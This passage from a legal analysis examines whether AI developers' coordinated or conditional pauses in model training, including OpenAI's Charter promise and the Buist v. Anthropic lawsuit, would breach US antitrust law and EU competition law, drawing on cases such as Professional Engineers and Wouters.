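So a conditional announcement may be lawful and still lead to a decade of litigation. A could reduce the risk by not making its pause depend on its rivals' promises. It could say "We will resume when our safeguards pass this test," which commits only A. Or it could say "We will resume if we see a competitor release a comparable model," and so refer to its rivals without asking them for anything. The second statement would do less to reassure B, which would learn only that A may end its pause as soon as someone else refuses to join.

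Anthropic's policy already makes some of its stricter safety measures depend on confidence that other developers are doing the same. The policy does not set a price or a common release date, and a rival that adopts better safeguards can continue to compete. A policy that makes training itself conditional on what rivals do is harder to defend.

In the third variant, B pauses one day after a private call with A. A plaintiff could point to the call, its timing and B's sudden change of practice, which could well be enough to survive a motion to dismiss. B's records might still protect it. If they show that its own test produced an alarming result on Monday, its safety committee recommended a halt on Tuesday, and A telephoned on Wednesday, then stopping on Thursday would look like the end of a process that began without A. If B had run no test and first wrote down its reasons on Friday, a jury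 would be more likely to believe that the call caused the pause.

### Grading voluntary pauses and the Charter

Felstead lists ways AI developers could collaborate, including an agreement to pause when a model breaches certain safety thresholds, and credits that idea to Alaga and Schuett. The voluntary version of their scheme relies on public pressure instead of an agreement. If developers really decide separately whether to pause, this is conscious parallelism and the competition-law risk is low.

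The antitrust risk grows if developers prepare together. Suppose A, B and C all endorse the scheme at a conference, adopt identical thresholds and then pause within days of the first failure. A plaintiff could argue that the scheme was an invitation to act together and that the developers accepted it by pausing, as in *Interstate Circuit*. The developers would be safer if each wrote its own policy, with its own tests and its own conditions for resuming. But they would then find it harder to tell whether a rival's pause was comparable to their own.

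OpenAI made a much more drastic promise in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project", as Felstead quotes it. Although an open promise to stop competing looks alarming under competition law, OpenAI made this one alone and asked no rival for a promise in return. Rivals also could not predict much from it, since OpenAI decides which project is sufficiently aligned and close to success.

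Carrying out the promise would be riskier than making it. OpenAI could close its own project without anyone's consent, but it could hardly assist another company unless that company accepted the help. The two companies would have to agree on what help OpenAI would provide and what work it would give up, which would create an agreement between competitors for one to stop competing.

These grades are judgements based on the cases above, since no court has ruled on a pause in AI training.

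| Conduct | Risk under Section 1 | Risk of an unlawful invitation |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes its finding and pauses | Low | Low |
| A says publicly that it will pause if others do | Moderate; high if they answer that they will | Moderate |
| A privately asks whether B and C will pause | Low if they refuse; high if they say yes | Moderate to high |
| B pauses a day after a private call | High, unless B has earlier evidence of its own | Depends on what A said |
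| Voluntary coordinated pausing | Low; moderate if the developers design it together | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter promise | Low until OpenAI arranges to assist a rival, then high | Low |

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. Their lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, concerns public statements of this kind. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages, a court order against the conduct and a jury trial.

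The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay of 12 September was an offer, which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, accepted later that day by publicly supporting his proposals. The plaintiffs date the coordination from July 2026, when the leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

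The complaint cites no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses. Stan reports that its only factual sources are press reports and public statements by named executives. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs also cite the executives' own statements to argue that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption, and the next day Lehane, his policy chief, disclosed the safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

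The plaintiffs say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase from the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are invented. According to Tom's Hardware, they accept that AI may need to develop more slowly, but call the companies' approach a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani.

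The first reported dispute in court was about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. On 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse, as Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge denied the bid to separate, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling, the latest step reported, leaves open whether the companies made an agreement. By then the press had not reported an answer to that allegation from any of the four, or a ruling on whether the complaint meets the *Twombly* standard.

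### Whether endorsing an essay is a commitment

The plaintiffs can rely on *Interstate Circuit*. Amodei publicly invited his competitors to act together, they knew the others had received the same invitation, and three of them responded favourably within a day. The July statement also helps the plaintiffs, because in it the companies had acknowledged how hard it was to slow down alone. If slowing down made sense only as a group, a court might treat their replies as the assurances each needed. Lehane also disclosed weeks of private contact, during which the companies could have settled details that never appeared in public.

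The defendants' best answer is that nobody promised anything definite. A company that supports a slower pace has not specified which work it will stop, for how long, or how anyone will check. If OpenAI had started its largest training run on 13 September, it would have been hard to name a term it had broken. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* received exact demands and put them into their contracts, so the Supreme Court could compare the two. Here the plaintiffs have an invitation and some expressions of support, and they sued only six days after the essay appeared.

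The replies were also less uniform than the word "acceptance" suggests. Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption was about "providing this confidence", and in the passage Huamani quotes, it follows a sentence welcoming federal safety requirements. He may have meant testing and common standards, which do not require anyone to slow down. Under *Twombly*, a judge can read these remarks in their full context.

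Later events also look more like separate decisions. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed its own incidents, and UA.News mentioned no matching delay at OpenAI after Anthropic's delay in November. This evidence helps the defendants but does not clear them, because competitors can make an unlawful agreement and then fail to carry it out.

Private plaintiffs must show harm to win damages, and this may be their weakest point. At $20 a month, a subscriber paid about $4 for the six days between the essay and the lawsuit. To recover part of it, the subscriber would have to show how much better the product would have been without the alleged agreement. A court order is easier to justify because plaintiffs need to show only a threat of future harm.

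The argument about the waiver also seems weak. A company may ask for legal protection because it wants to do something risky later, or because it does not know what the law allows. If asking were proof of guilt, careful companies would stop asking. The request would matter more if the plaintiffs could show that the companies then held the conversations that Amodei thought required a waiver.

On the public record, the endorsements look more like opinions than commitments. A judge could reasonably dismiss a complaint based on them alone, though the invitation and the weeks of private talks make this a closer case than *Twombly*. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' notes and messages from those talks. A note with the words "we will pause our next run if you pause yours" would be far better evidence of an agreement than anything the executives said in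 public.

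## Whether safety can justify an agreement to pause

Suppose B and C accept the proposal in A's fourth message, and all three companies agree in writing to pause until their models meet a stated safety threshold. Because the agreement is in writing, a plaintiff could prove it without plus factors. The case would depend on whether the agreement restrains trade unreasonably, and above all on whether a court would consider the companies' reasons for making it.

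### Why agreements to produce less are usually illegal

An output restraint is an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or sell less than each would alone. It affects customers much as price fixing does. If three bakers in a town agree to bake a third fewer loaves, customers compete for the remaining bread and the price rises, even if the bakers never discuss price. In AI, the monthly fee might stay the same while subscribers waited longer for a better model. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as an output restriction, whether it limited the quantity, quality or release pace of the companies' products.

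Courts normally apply the per se rule to agreements to limit output because they consider them very likely to harm competition. Holland & Knight doubts that even a compelling safety reason would save an agreement that a court classed as "naked", meaning its only purpose was to stifle competition.

A could reply that its purpose is to prevent an epidemic, but a good motive does not usually keep a restraint from being naked. Courts look for a joint activity that the restraint helps the companies carry out, such as making a product together, and three companies that merely stop work at the same time have no such activity.

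### When courts apply the rule of reason

In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), a television network challenged the blanket licences sold by two organisations that thousands of composers had joined. Each licence let a broadcaster perform any song in the organisation's catalogue for one fee. The composers had literally fixed a price together, but the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule. Their agreement had created a new product, because no composer could offer such a licence alone and a network could hardly negotiate over every song. Composers also remained free to sell rights to their own songs separately.

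*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) shows that a defendant may escape the per se rule and still lose. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged a limit on how many football games members of the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, could show on television. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a sports league needs some agreements between competitors, such as those on the size of the field and the number of players, which it mentions in a passage that Felstead quotes. It therefore applied the rule of reason, but still condemned the television limits because football can be played without a cap on broadcasts.

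The idea behind both cases is much older than the Sherman Act. In *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the bakery's area for a limited time, and an English court upheld the promise. A bakery is worth more to a buyer if the seller can't open another one across the street, so the promise made the sale easier. Lawyers call such a limit an ancillary restraint because it serves a legitimate transaction or project. The American agencies' guidelines of 2000, now withdrawn, extended this reasoning to joint projects between competitors. As Felstead quotes them, the limit had to be "reasonably necessary to achieve" the project's "procompetitive benefits".

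A, B and C could legitimately design a pathogen test together, share its cost and compare methods. Some restrictions would be ancillary to that joint project. For example, the companies could promise not to train their models on the test questions, since doing so would make the scores worthless. They might also be able to promise to keep a model off the market for the two weeks in which the other companies' staff were examining it.

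A promise to stop training after a bad result is different, because the test works equally well whether or not anyone pauses afterwards. The pause is therefore not necessary to the testing. A could instead describe the pause itself as the joint project, but then the pause would no longer be ancillary to anything.

### The engineers' safety defence

The Supreme Court addressed a safety defence most fully in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). About 12,000 of the society's 69,000 members were consulting engineers, who designed structures such as bridges, airports and factories. The society's code of ethics forbade them to give clients prices they could compare before choosing an engineer. A client picked an engineer on background and reputation, then discussed the fee, and could try another engineer if they could not agree. An engineer whose client insisted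 on competing bids had to withdraw.

The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the ban and defended it as a protection for the public. It argued that careful design is difficult and expensive, so an engineer who has to offer the lowest price will be tempted to do less of it, and the structure may be dangerous.

The argument had some merit. Engineering fees made up about 5% of construction costs, but the engineer's work determined between 50% and 80% of those costs. On a $10 million bridge, the fee would be about $500,000. A client that negotiated a fifth off the fee would save $100,000, but would lose all of that if the lower-priced design added 1% to the cost of the bridge, even if the bridge was perfectly safe.

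The trial court rejected the defence without deciding whether bidding led to unsafe work, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court did not need to decide this. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only an agreement's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and judges may not reopen that question for one industry. An industry that believes it should be treated differently must ask Congress for an exemption.

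The society's defence also amounted to an admission that the ban weakened price competition, because the ban could prevent careless work only if it kept fees higher than bidding would have. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A's proposal has the same difficulty, because a joint pause reduces the danger only if B and C do less than they would have without it. Evidence that the pause will work is therefore also evidence that it will reduce output.

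The physical danger made no difference to the Court. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, and the Court thought that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act. The opinion does not suggest that a large enough danger would change the rule, though A could rightly argue that a defective car cannot start an epidemic.

The decision does leave some room for safety. The Court treated safety and quality as things companies compete on, and it accepted that ethical rules can help competition, for example by preventing deceptively low bids. It also left a client free to care more about quality than price, and an individual engineer free to decline to quote a fee before understanding the project. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers by a method like the society's, but this did not help the society, because one buyer's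 decision to ignore price does not entitle sellers to impose that choice on every other buyer.

A footnote in the opinion is more promising for A. According to the footnote, courts have upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety that had no anticompetitive effect and served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. But the case cited there concerned one manufacturer's conditions for a distributor, not an agreement between rivals.

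Only five of the eight justices who took part joined the Court's reasoning on the rule of reason. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, preferred to leave open whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a profession's rules. But he found the engineers' ban far too broad, because it stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even if the client had given each one full details of the project. A judge willing to consider safety would probably examine the breadth of A's pause just as closely.

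Antitrust specialists still disagree about how much the decision rules out. One expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 thought it arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition, and feared that people would soon seek the same treatment for other social goals. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate safety cooperation, but warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

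### The dentists and the trial lawyers

The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers would draw the wrong conclusions from X-rays alone and refuse to pay for proper care. The Court judged the agreement under the rule of reason but still found it unlawful. It saw the dentists' defence as a version of the engineers', because both assumed that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. A developer that agreed to pause could therefore avoid the per se rule and still lose for the same reason.

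*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is worse for A. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who represented poor criminal defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new appointments until the city raised their fees, which it did after about two weeks. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees had been too low and that raising them had improved representation, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. It compared per se rules to speed limits, which apply even to a driver who has not endangered anyone.

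The lawyers were free to lobby the city together for better pay, but not to jointly withhold their services until they got it. Similarly, A, B and C may together ask Congress to require a pause, but this does not entitle them to agree among themselves to pause while they wait.

A can point out that the lawyers wanted more money, while a developer that pauses gives up sales. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a joint pause would also let each developer delay spending on training.

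### The carmakers' cooperation on pollution

A 1969 case against American carmakers illustrates why courts are suspicious when competitors cooperate for the public good. Exhaust fumes caused about 60% of American air pollution at the time, and the federal government had encouraged the manufacturers to develop pollution controls together. The Justice Department then sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had used this cooperation to delay the controls. According to Pop History Dig, a popular history website, the suit became known as the "smog conspiracy" case and covered a 16-year period.

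One of the devices fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, General Motors had developed it, and it cost the buyer only $5 to $10. Manufacturers fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models on. The government claimed that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. It also accused their executives of lying when they said that new exhaust controls would be technologically impossible for all 1966 models. It said the companies met that date only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

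Such an agreement would appeal to the manufacturers because the first company to fit a pollution device pays for it and may have to raise its prices, while everyone in the city breathes the cleaner air. If all the companies wait, none of them loses customers by going first. Without the agreement, however, competition might have pushed one company to fit the device anyway, especially if regulators could then point to its cars as proof that the device worked.

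The case is good evidence of what enforcers fear but weaker evidence of what the carmakers did, because the government never proved its claims at trial. As the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled after eight months of negotiation, without admitting liability. States and cities tried to join the case, mostly because a finding of guilt would have helped them claim triple damages, but the judge refused. The settlement took effect in October 1969, and the Supreme Court affirmed it in March 1970. Private suits did not settle the facts about delay either. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing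 the devices.

Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) summarises the settlement, which barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emissions standards. The first prohibition makes sense even though sharing a pollution device should spread it faster, because a company has less reason to invent a better device if it must immediately give the invention to its competitors. A's first message does not create this problem because it shares a safeguard that already exists, but an agreement to share every future safeguard might.

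A's pause would delay a dangerous product, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed the remedy. But a badly written agreement could delay both. If A, B and C all promised to introduce a new biosecurity filter in March, a company that had its filter ready in January might wait. They should agree on a minimum standard instead of a common date. Alaga and Schuett's scheme needs similar care because, in Felstead's summary, developers would also stop publishing related research during a pause. Some secrecy about a pathogen makes sense, but a joint ban on publication could keep outsiders from working on protections.

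### The best argument for a lawful pause

Since only effects on competition count under the law, the best defence of A's proposal would have to show that the pause helps competition. A could argue that preventing a catastrophe protects future output, because no company can sell a product that destroys its own market. It could add that a common safety test would make customers trust AI and buy more of it, and that the harm to competition would be small because the pause would be narrow and temporary.

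David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defends part of this argument. After Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, Lawrence wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, according to the French technology site Clubic. He also thought the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them.

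His claim about output fits the legal test better than the engineers' defence did, because a court could accept it without valuing safety above competition. Whether it is true depends on how likely an accident is and what it would do to the market. Suppose that, without a pause or an accident, the AI industry would produce the same output each year for ten years, and that a joint pause would reduce the total by half a year's output. If an accident would permanently end the market at the start of this period, a pause that completely removed the danger would increase expected output only if the chance of an accident had been above 5%. If an accident would close the market for two years, the chance would have to be above 25%.

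The second case is probably closer to A's. A pathogen attack could kill a great many people without destroying the demand for AI. The deaths would be the best reason to pause, but they would count for little in a calculation of market output. The engineers could also have made an argument about output, since a series of collapsed bridges would presumably reduce demand for engineers, but the Court showed no interest in such calculations.

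The argument about trust is hard to reconcile with *Broadcast Music*, where customers could not have had the blanket licence without the composers' agreement. A common test could give customers something new, a way to compare the safety of competing models. But the companies could provide that by publishing their results and letting customers decide whether to buy a model that failed, without keeping it off the market. In *NCAA*, the Court also rejected the argument that the association could limit broadcasts to protect ticket sales, because the rule of reason does not let competitors shield a product from competition on the assumption that it will lose.

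A has a good reply to the suggestion that customers should decide, which is that most victims of an attack would not be customers, so even well-informed customers might buy a dangerous model. Economists call harm to such third parties external and would not expect competition to prevent it. However, the engineers' case also involved external harm, since people who drive over a bridge do not choose its engineer, and the Court thought that Congress should deal with such problems.

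The last argument is that the pause would be narrow and temporary. In *Mitchel*, limits on time and place helped justify the baker's promise because it was part of a legitimate sale. The trial lawyers' boycott lasted only two weeks and was still illegal per se, and the carmakers faced a lawsuit partly over an alleged one-year delay to one cheap device. A short pause does less damage than a long one, but a court would consider that only after deciding to apply the rule of reason.

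John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told reporters that the developers had harmed their own case by the way they described their plans, according to Clubic. He said competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated intention. The developers could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that agree to slow development together from those that jointly invest in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

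Bergmayer's alternative, a joint safety protocol, could change the companies' conduct as well as the wording. New wording alone would not help. Under the protocol, a company that finished its safeguards quickly could release its model quickly, whereas under an agreed slowdown it would have to wait for the others.

Competitors can also break the law by agreeing not to improve their products. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and formerly second in command at the Antitrust Division, warns that developers could be accused of this if they collectively agreed not to deploy safety measures, according to Clubic. The European Commission has fined carmakers for similar conduct. Alford's warning does not apply to A's message, because A is proposing more safety. But customers value a model's skill as well as its safety, and a plaintiff could use the same theory against an agreement not to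 make models more capable.

Bergmayer's view fits the cases better than Lawrence's. Lawrence may be right that preventing a catastrophe would preserve output, but the companies would still need a joint project that required the pause. Lawrence's post, as Clubic reports it, does not identify one. Felstead is more hopeful about most other safety cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing incident reports. He thinks courts would probably uphold it under the rule of reason.

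### Four drafts of A's proposal

A can word its proposal in many ways. The four invented drafts below run from the broadest to the narrowest.

1. "None of us will release a new model for a year."
2. "None of us will train a model with strong biology skills until all three of us agree that it is safe."
3. "If any company's model fails the pathogen test, we will all stop training similar models for up to 90 days. Anyone may leave on 14 days' notice."
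4. "None of us will release a model that fails the pathogen test until it passes."

The risk ratings are again judgements based on the cases.

| Draft | Models it stops | When the restriction ends | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All new models, safe or not | After a year | Very high: probably illegal per se |
| 2 | All models with strong biology skills, safe or not | When the three rivals agree | Very high: probably illegal per se |
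| 3 | Similar models from all three companies, including any that pass | Within 90 days | High: a weak argument for the rule of reason |
| 4 | Only models that fail | When the model passes | Moderate to high: a better argument for the rule of reason, but an uncertain result |

The most important difference is whether the agreement stops a model that is not dangerous. Suppose that A's model fails the pathogen test and B's passes. Under draft 1, B still has to wait a year. Under draft 3, B has to stop training for up to 90 days because of a fault in A's model. Under draft 4, B can release its model the next day and try to win A's customers. The companies still compete, and each has a strong reason to improve its safeguards because the first to pass can sell first. This makes draft 4 look less like an output restraint and more like a minimum safety standard.

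Narrowing the subject is not enough. Draft 2 concerns only biology, but it would stop even a safe model that was excellent at biology. A limit on the resources or methods used to develop models has the same fault. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei suggested coordination might extend to the computing power companies use for training, the structure of their training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A ceiling on computing power would restrict safe and dangerous models alike, so its legal risk is close to that of draft 1.

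An objective trigger matters almost as much. In draft 2, B cannot resume work until A and C consent, and A and C profit for as long as they refuse. A test with a fixed pass mark removes their power to hold B back, if nobody with a commercial interest can change the mark. The companies could still abuse draft 4 by choosing a test that a particular competitor was likely to fail for reasons unrelated to danger.

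Felstead thinks the mutual-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme could help the companies argue for the rule of reason, because the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But he warns that the arrangement may work like a coordinated output restraint, because one company's failure stops another company's work. Draft 3 has this problem, and hiring an auditor would not remove it. Felstead sees no antitrust violation if a law requires the pause.

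The length of the pause matters less than A might expect. Shortening the pause in draft 1 from a year to a month would reduce the harm to customers, and so perhaps the damages, but the companies would still be agreeing not to release anything. If a court applied the rule of reason, a time limit would help show that the restriction went no further than necessary. In draft 4, the best limit is the test result, because a fixed period could keep a model off the market after its developer had made it safe.

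The freedom to leave a pause has a similarly limited effect. Members of a price-fixing cartel can usually leave whenever they like, and the cartel is still unlawful. In *Broadcast Music*, the composers' freedom to sell their songs separately helped because it gave customers an alternative to the joint product. A right to leave a pause gives customers no alternative until a developer uses it.

If the evidence of danger is moderately strong, a pause agreement could include a right to leave with little loss of safety, because in the hypothetical game neither developer then wants to leave while the other pauses. If the evidence is weak, an agreement that either developer can leave would soon collapse.

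Under the per se rule, neither the companies' sincerity nor the severity of the danger would rescue drafts 1 and 2.

Draft 4 could be safer still. A drug company might have a legitimate use for a model that failed the test, and could sue because the three leading developers had all agreed not to supply one. An exception for laboratories that each developer checks for itself would address that complaint and still keep the model from the general public. The companies should also say whether they run the test with the safeguards switched on. With safeguards on, a developer can pass by adding a good filter, but with them off, it may have to remove the model's knowledge of biology, which would restrict the product much more.

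Even an improved draft 4 would carry a serious risk, because competitors would still be agreeing not to sell something that customers want. They would have to persuade a judge that a shared minimum standard was closer to the rules of a football match than to the engineers' ban on bidding. Draft 4 would also give A less than it wanted, because B and C could sign it and keep training their models even though A had stopped training its own.

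## How European and British competition law judges the same messages

A, B and C also sell their models in Europe, so complying with American law is not enough. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that restrict competition within the EU, even if the companies make them in California. It is stricter than Section 1 about competitors who merely exchange information. But it also contains a written exemption, under which A can argue that a pause does more good than harm.

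### Agreements, concerted practices and the exemption

Article 101(1) forbids agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and concerted practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its list of examples includes limiting production, technical development or investment, and a joint pause in training would limit all three.

A restriction "by object" is conduct so likely to harm competition that an authority doesn't have to prove actual harm. This resembles the American per se rule, except that the companies may still claim the exemption. For all other conduct, the authority must show a restriction "by effect", which means comparing the market with what it would have been without that conduct.

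Under Article 101(3), an agreement is exempt if the companies prove that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

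The European Commission used to confirm in individual cases that an agreement met these conditions. It issued formal exemption decisions and less formal "comfort letters" until a 2003 regulation changed the system, according to ICC's *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL* (2023). Companies now normally assess their own agreements, and if they are wrong, the Commission can fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. They can still ask the Commission for informal guidance on a novel question, and a pause over a pathogen would certainly be one.

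### When one exchange is enough

In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. Representatives of the five Dutch mobile operators had met in June 2001 and discussed cutting the standard payments to dealers who signed up subscribers. The Court also confirmed that a company that receives a competitor's confidential information and stays in the market is presumed to use that information unless it proves otherwise.

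An American plaintiff who relied on the exchange alone would still have to prove that it harmed competition. In *Banco BPN* (2024), the Court of Justice confirmed that in the EU an exchange can be a restriction by object even without a wider agreement. Fourteen Portuguese banks had exchanged information about loans for more than a decade, including planned changes to their terms and each bank's recent lending figures. The Court thought it was enough for the information to be confidential and strategic, so that it could remove uncertainty about how a competitor would behave.

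### A's first three messages

The European Commission rewrote the chapter on information exchange in its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) to reflect the newer cases. The chapter identifies types of information whose exchange has counted as a restriction by object, including prices, current and future production capacity, business strategy, and the future characteristics of a product that matter to consumers.

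Most of A's first message is safe by this standard. B learns nothing about A's capacity or strategy from a test method or a description of how a novice might misuse a model. A score for an unreleased model is riskier under EU law than under American law, because skill in biology is a future product characteristic that some customers would pay for. If an authority treated the score as strategic, A could not defend itself by showing that B had continued training and that no customer had been harmed. Removing the score is therefore even more important than under American law.

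Van Bael & Bellis (2023), a Brussels law firm, found that the guidelines leave substantial uncertainty about when exchanging current or recent information is a restriction by object. The guidelines are clearer about safeguards such as "clean teams", small groups that may see a competitor's information but take no part in commercial decisions. B's biosecurity staff could form such a team.

The second message is much harder to defend. The news that A has stopped training concerns its current production, and the resumption date concerns its future production. A single message can be enough for an infringement, even if B doesn't reply. If B stays silent and remains in the market, an authority may presume that it accepted the information and took it into account. The guidelines advise a company in B's position to state clearly that it does not want such information, or to report the message to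 a competition authority. B's lawyers would therefore probably send a formal objection, even if A meant the message as a friendly warning about pathogens.

A can avoid most of this by announcing the pause publicly. Under the guidelines, a genuinely public announcement does not usually amount to a concerted practice, although it can if companies use announcements to signal their intentions to each other. According to Van Bael & Bellis, the Commission's approach to signalling focuses on the benefit to consumers. A customer planning to buy A's next model benefits from knowing it will be late. That customer would have little use for a sentence about how long A expects "responsible competitors" to wait, but B would be very interested in it.

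In its third message, A asks whether B and C will pause as well. In a 2000 case about cement producers, an EU court held that there is a concerted practice when one competitor discloses its intentions to another that requested the disclosure or at least accepted it. A's question is such a request. If B answers "yes, in January", those two emails probably amount to a concerted practice, even though neither developer has promised anything.

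### Whether the public interest can take a pause outside Article 101

The fourth message proposes an agreement, so A would need a justification. It might first cite *Wouters* (2002), in which the Court of Justice upheld a rule of the Dutch bar that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, since a combined firm could have offered clients a wider service. But the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary to keep lawyers independent and loyal to their clients, so the rule did not infringe what is now Article 101. In 2006 the Court applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. The U.S. Supreme Court had refused to weigh public safety in this way when it ruled against the engineers.

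The Court of Justice narrowed this route in *European Superleague Company* (2023), a case about rules that let football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, block rival competitions. It held that the *Wouters* reasoning does not apply to restrictions by object, which can be justified only under the four conditions of Article 101(3).

For A, much therefore depends on whether its pause restricts competition by object. *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008) suggests that a broad pause would. Ireland's main beef processors had far more capacity than they needed and planned to cut it by about a quarter. Those that stayed in business would pay the others to leave. The processors argued that the plan would rescue an industry in crisis. The Court held that it was still a restriction by object, and that its aims mattered only under the exemption.

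A can point out that courts interpret the category narrowly and must consider an agreement's legal and economic context. That argument could help the narrowest of the four invented drafts, under which each company holds back only a model that fails the pathogen test, because the companies would still compete to pass it. The argument would not help a promise to release nothing for a year.

*Wouters* also concerned the Dutch bar, a professional body with legal authority to make rules for its members. Three companies that write rules for themselves are not much like it, and a standards body for the whole industry would be only somewhat closer.

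### The four conditions applied to a pause

A could present the avoided danger as the benefit that the first condition requires. The Commission traditionally looks for economic efficiencies, such as lower costs or better products, but it has also accepted environmental benefits. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes a Commission opinion on French winemakers who cooperated to use fewer pesticides and produce more sustainably, and says the opinion signalled a more flexible approach to non-economic benefits. A should be careful with this precedent, because farming, unlike AI, has its own exemption for sustainability agreements.

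Under the second condition, the benefit must make up for the harm to the customers who bear it. Under the guidelines, companies may count a benefit to society only to the extent that those customers share it. Suppose, for example, that 50 million of the EU's roughly 450 million residents subscribe to the three models, that the pause costs each subscriber €6 (€300 million in all), and that an attack would cost the average resident €10,000.

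- If the pause reduces the chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000, it is worth €10 to each resident. Subscribers gain €500 million, which is more than they lose.
- If it reduces the chance by 1 in 2,000, it is worth €5 to each resident. Subscribers gain only €250 million, so the pause fails the condition, although residents as a whole gain €2.25 billion.

This is still a better hearing than A would get in an American court, where the deaths caused by an attack would barely count. But A would need evidence for its estimate of the probability, and a finding based on one laboratory test can't reliably show whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000.

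A's argument on the third condition, indispensability, depends on what B and C would do without an agreement. If the evidence is strong enough for each developer to pause alone, as in the invented game, the agreement is not indispensable. If the evidence is middling, A could argue that nothing short of an agreement would work. A's case for an exemption is therefore better when its evidence of danger is somewhat weaker, provided the evidence still satisfies the first two conditions. The Commission could also reply that it has the legal power to restrict a dangerous model itself.

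The fourth condition requires some competition to continue, which conflicts with the purpose of the pause, because the pause has to include every developer that could soon release a similar model to make the public safer. A halt to all training by the three leaders probably would not satisfy both requirements, but a pause limited to models that fail one test might, since the companies could still compete with their existing models and with new ones that pass.

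Joint research has its own exemption, under a regulation that the Commission renewed in 2023. Felstead quotes the reasoning behind it, which is that companies that pool complementary skills can bring better products to market sooner. A, B and C might use the exemption to develop a pathogen test together, though for competitors it normally applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The exemption generally excludes agreements that limit output or sales, so they could not add a pause to the research project and still claim it.

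### The carmakers that agreed not to do better

In the EU case closest to an agreement about AI safety, the Commission found on 8 July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had illegally restricted competition in cleaning the exhaust fumes of diesel cars.

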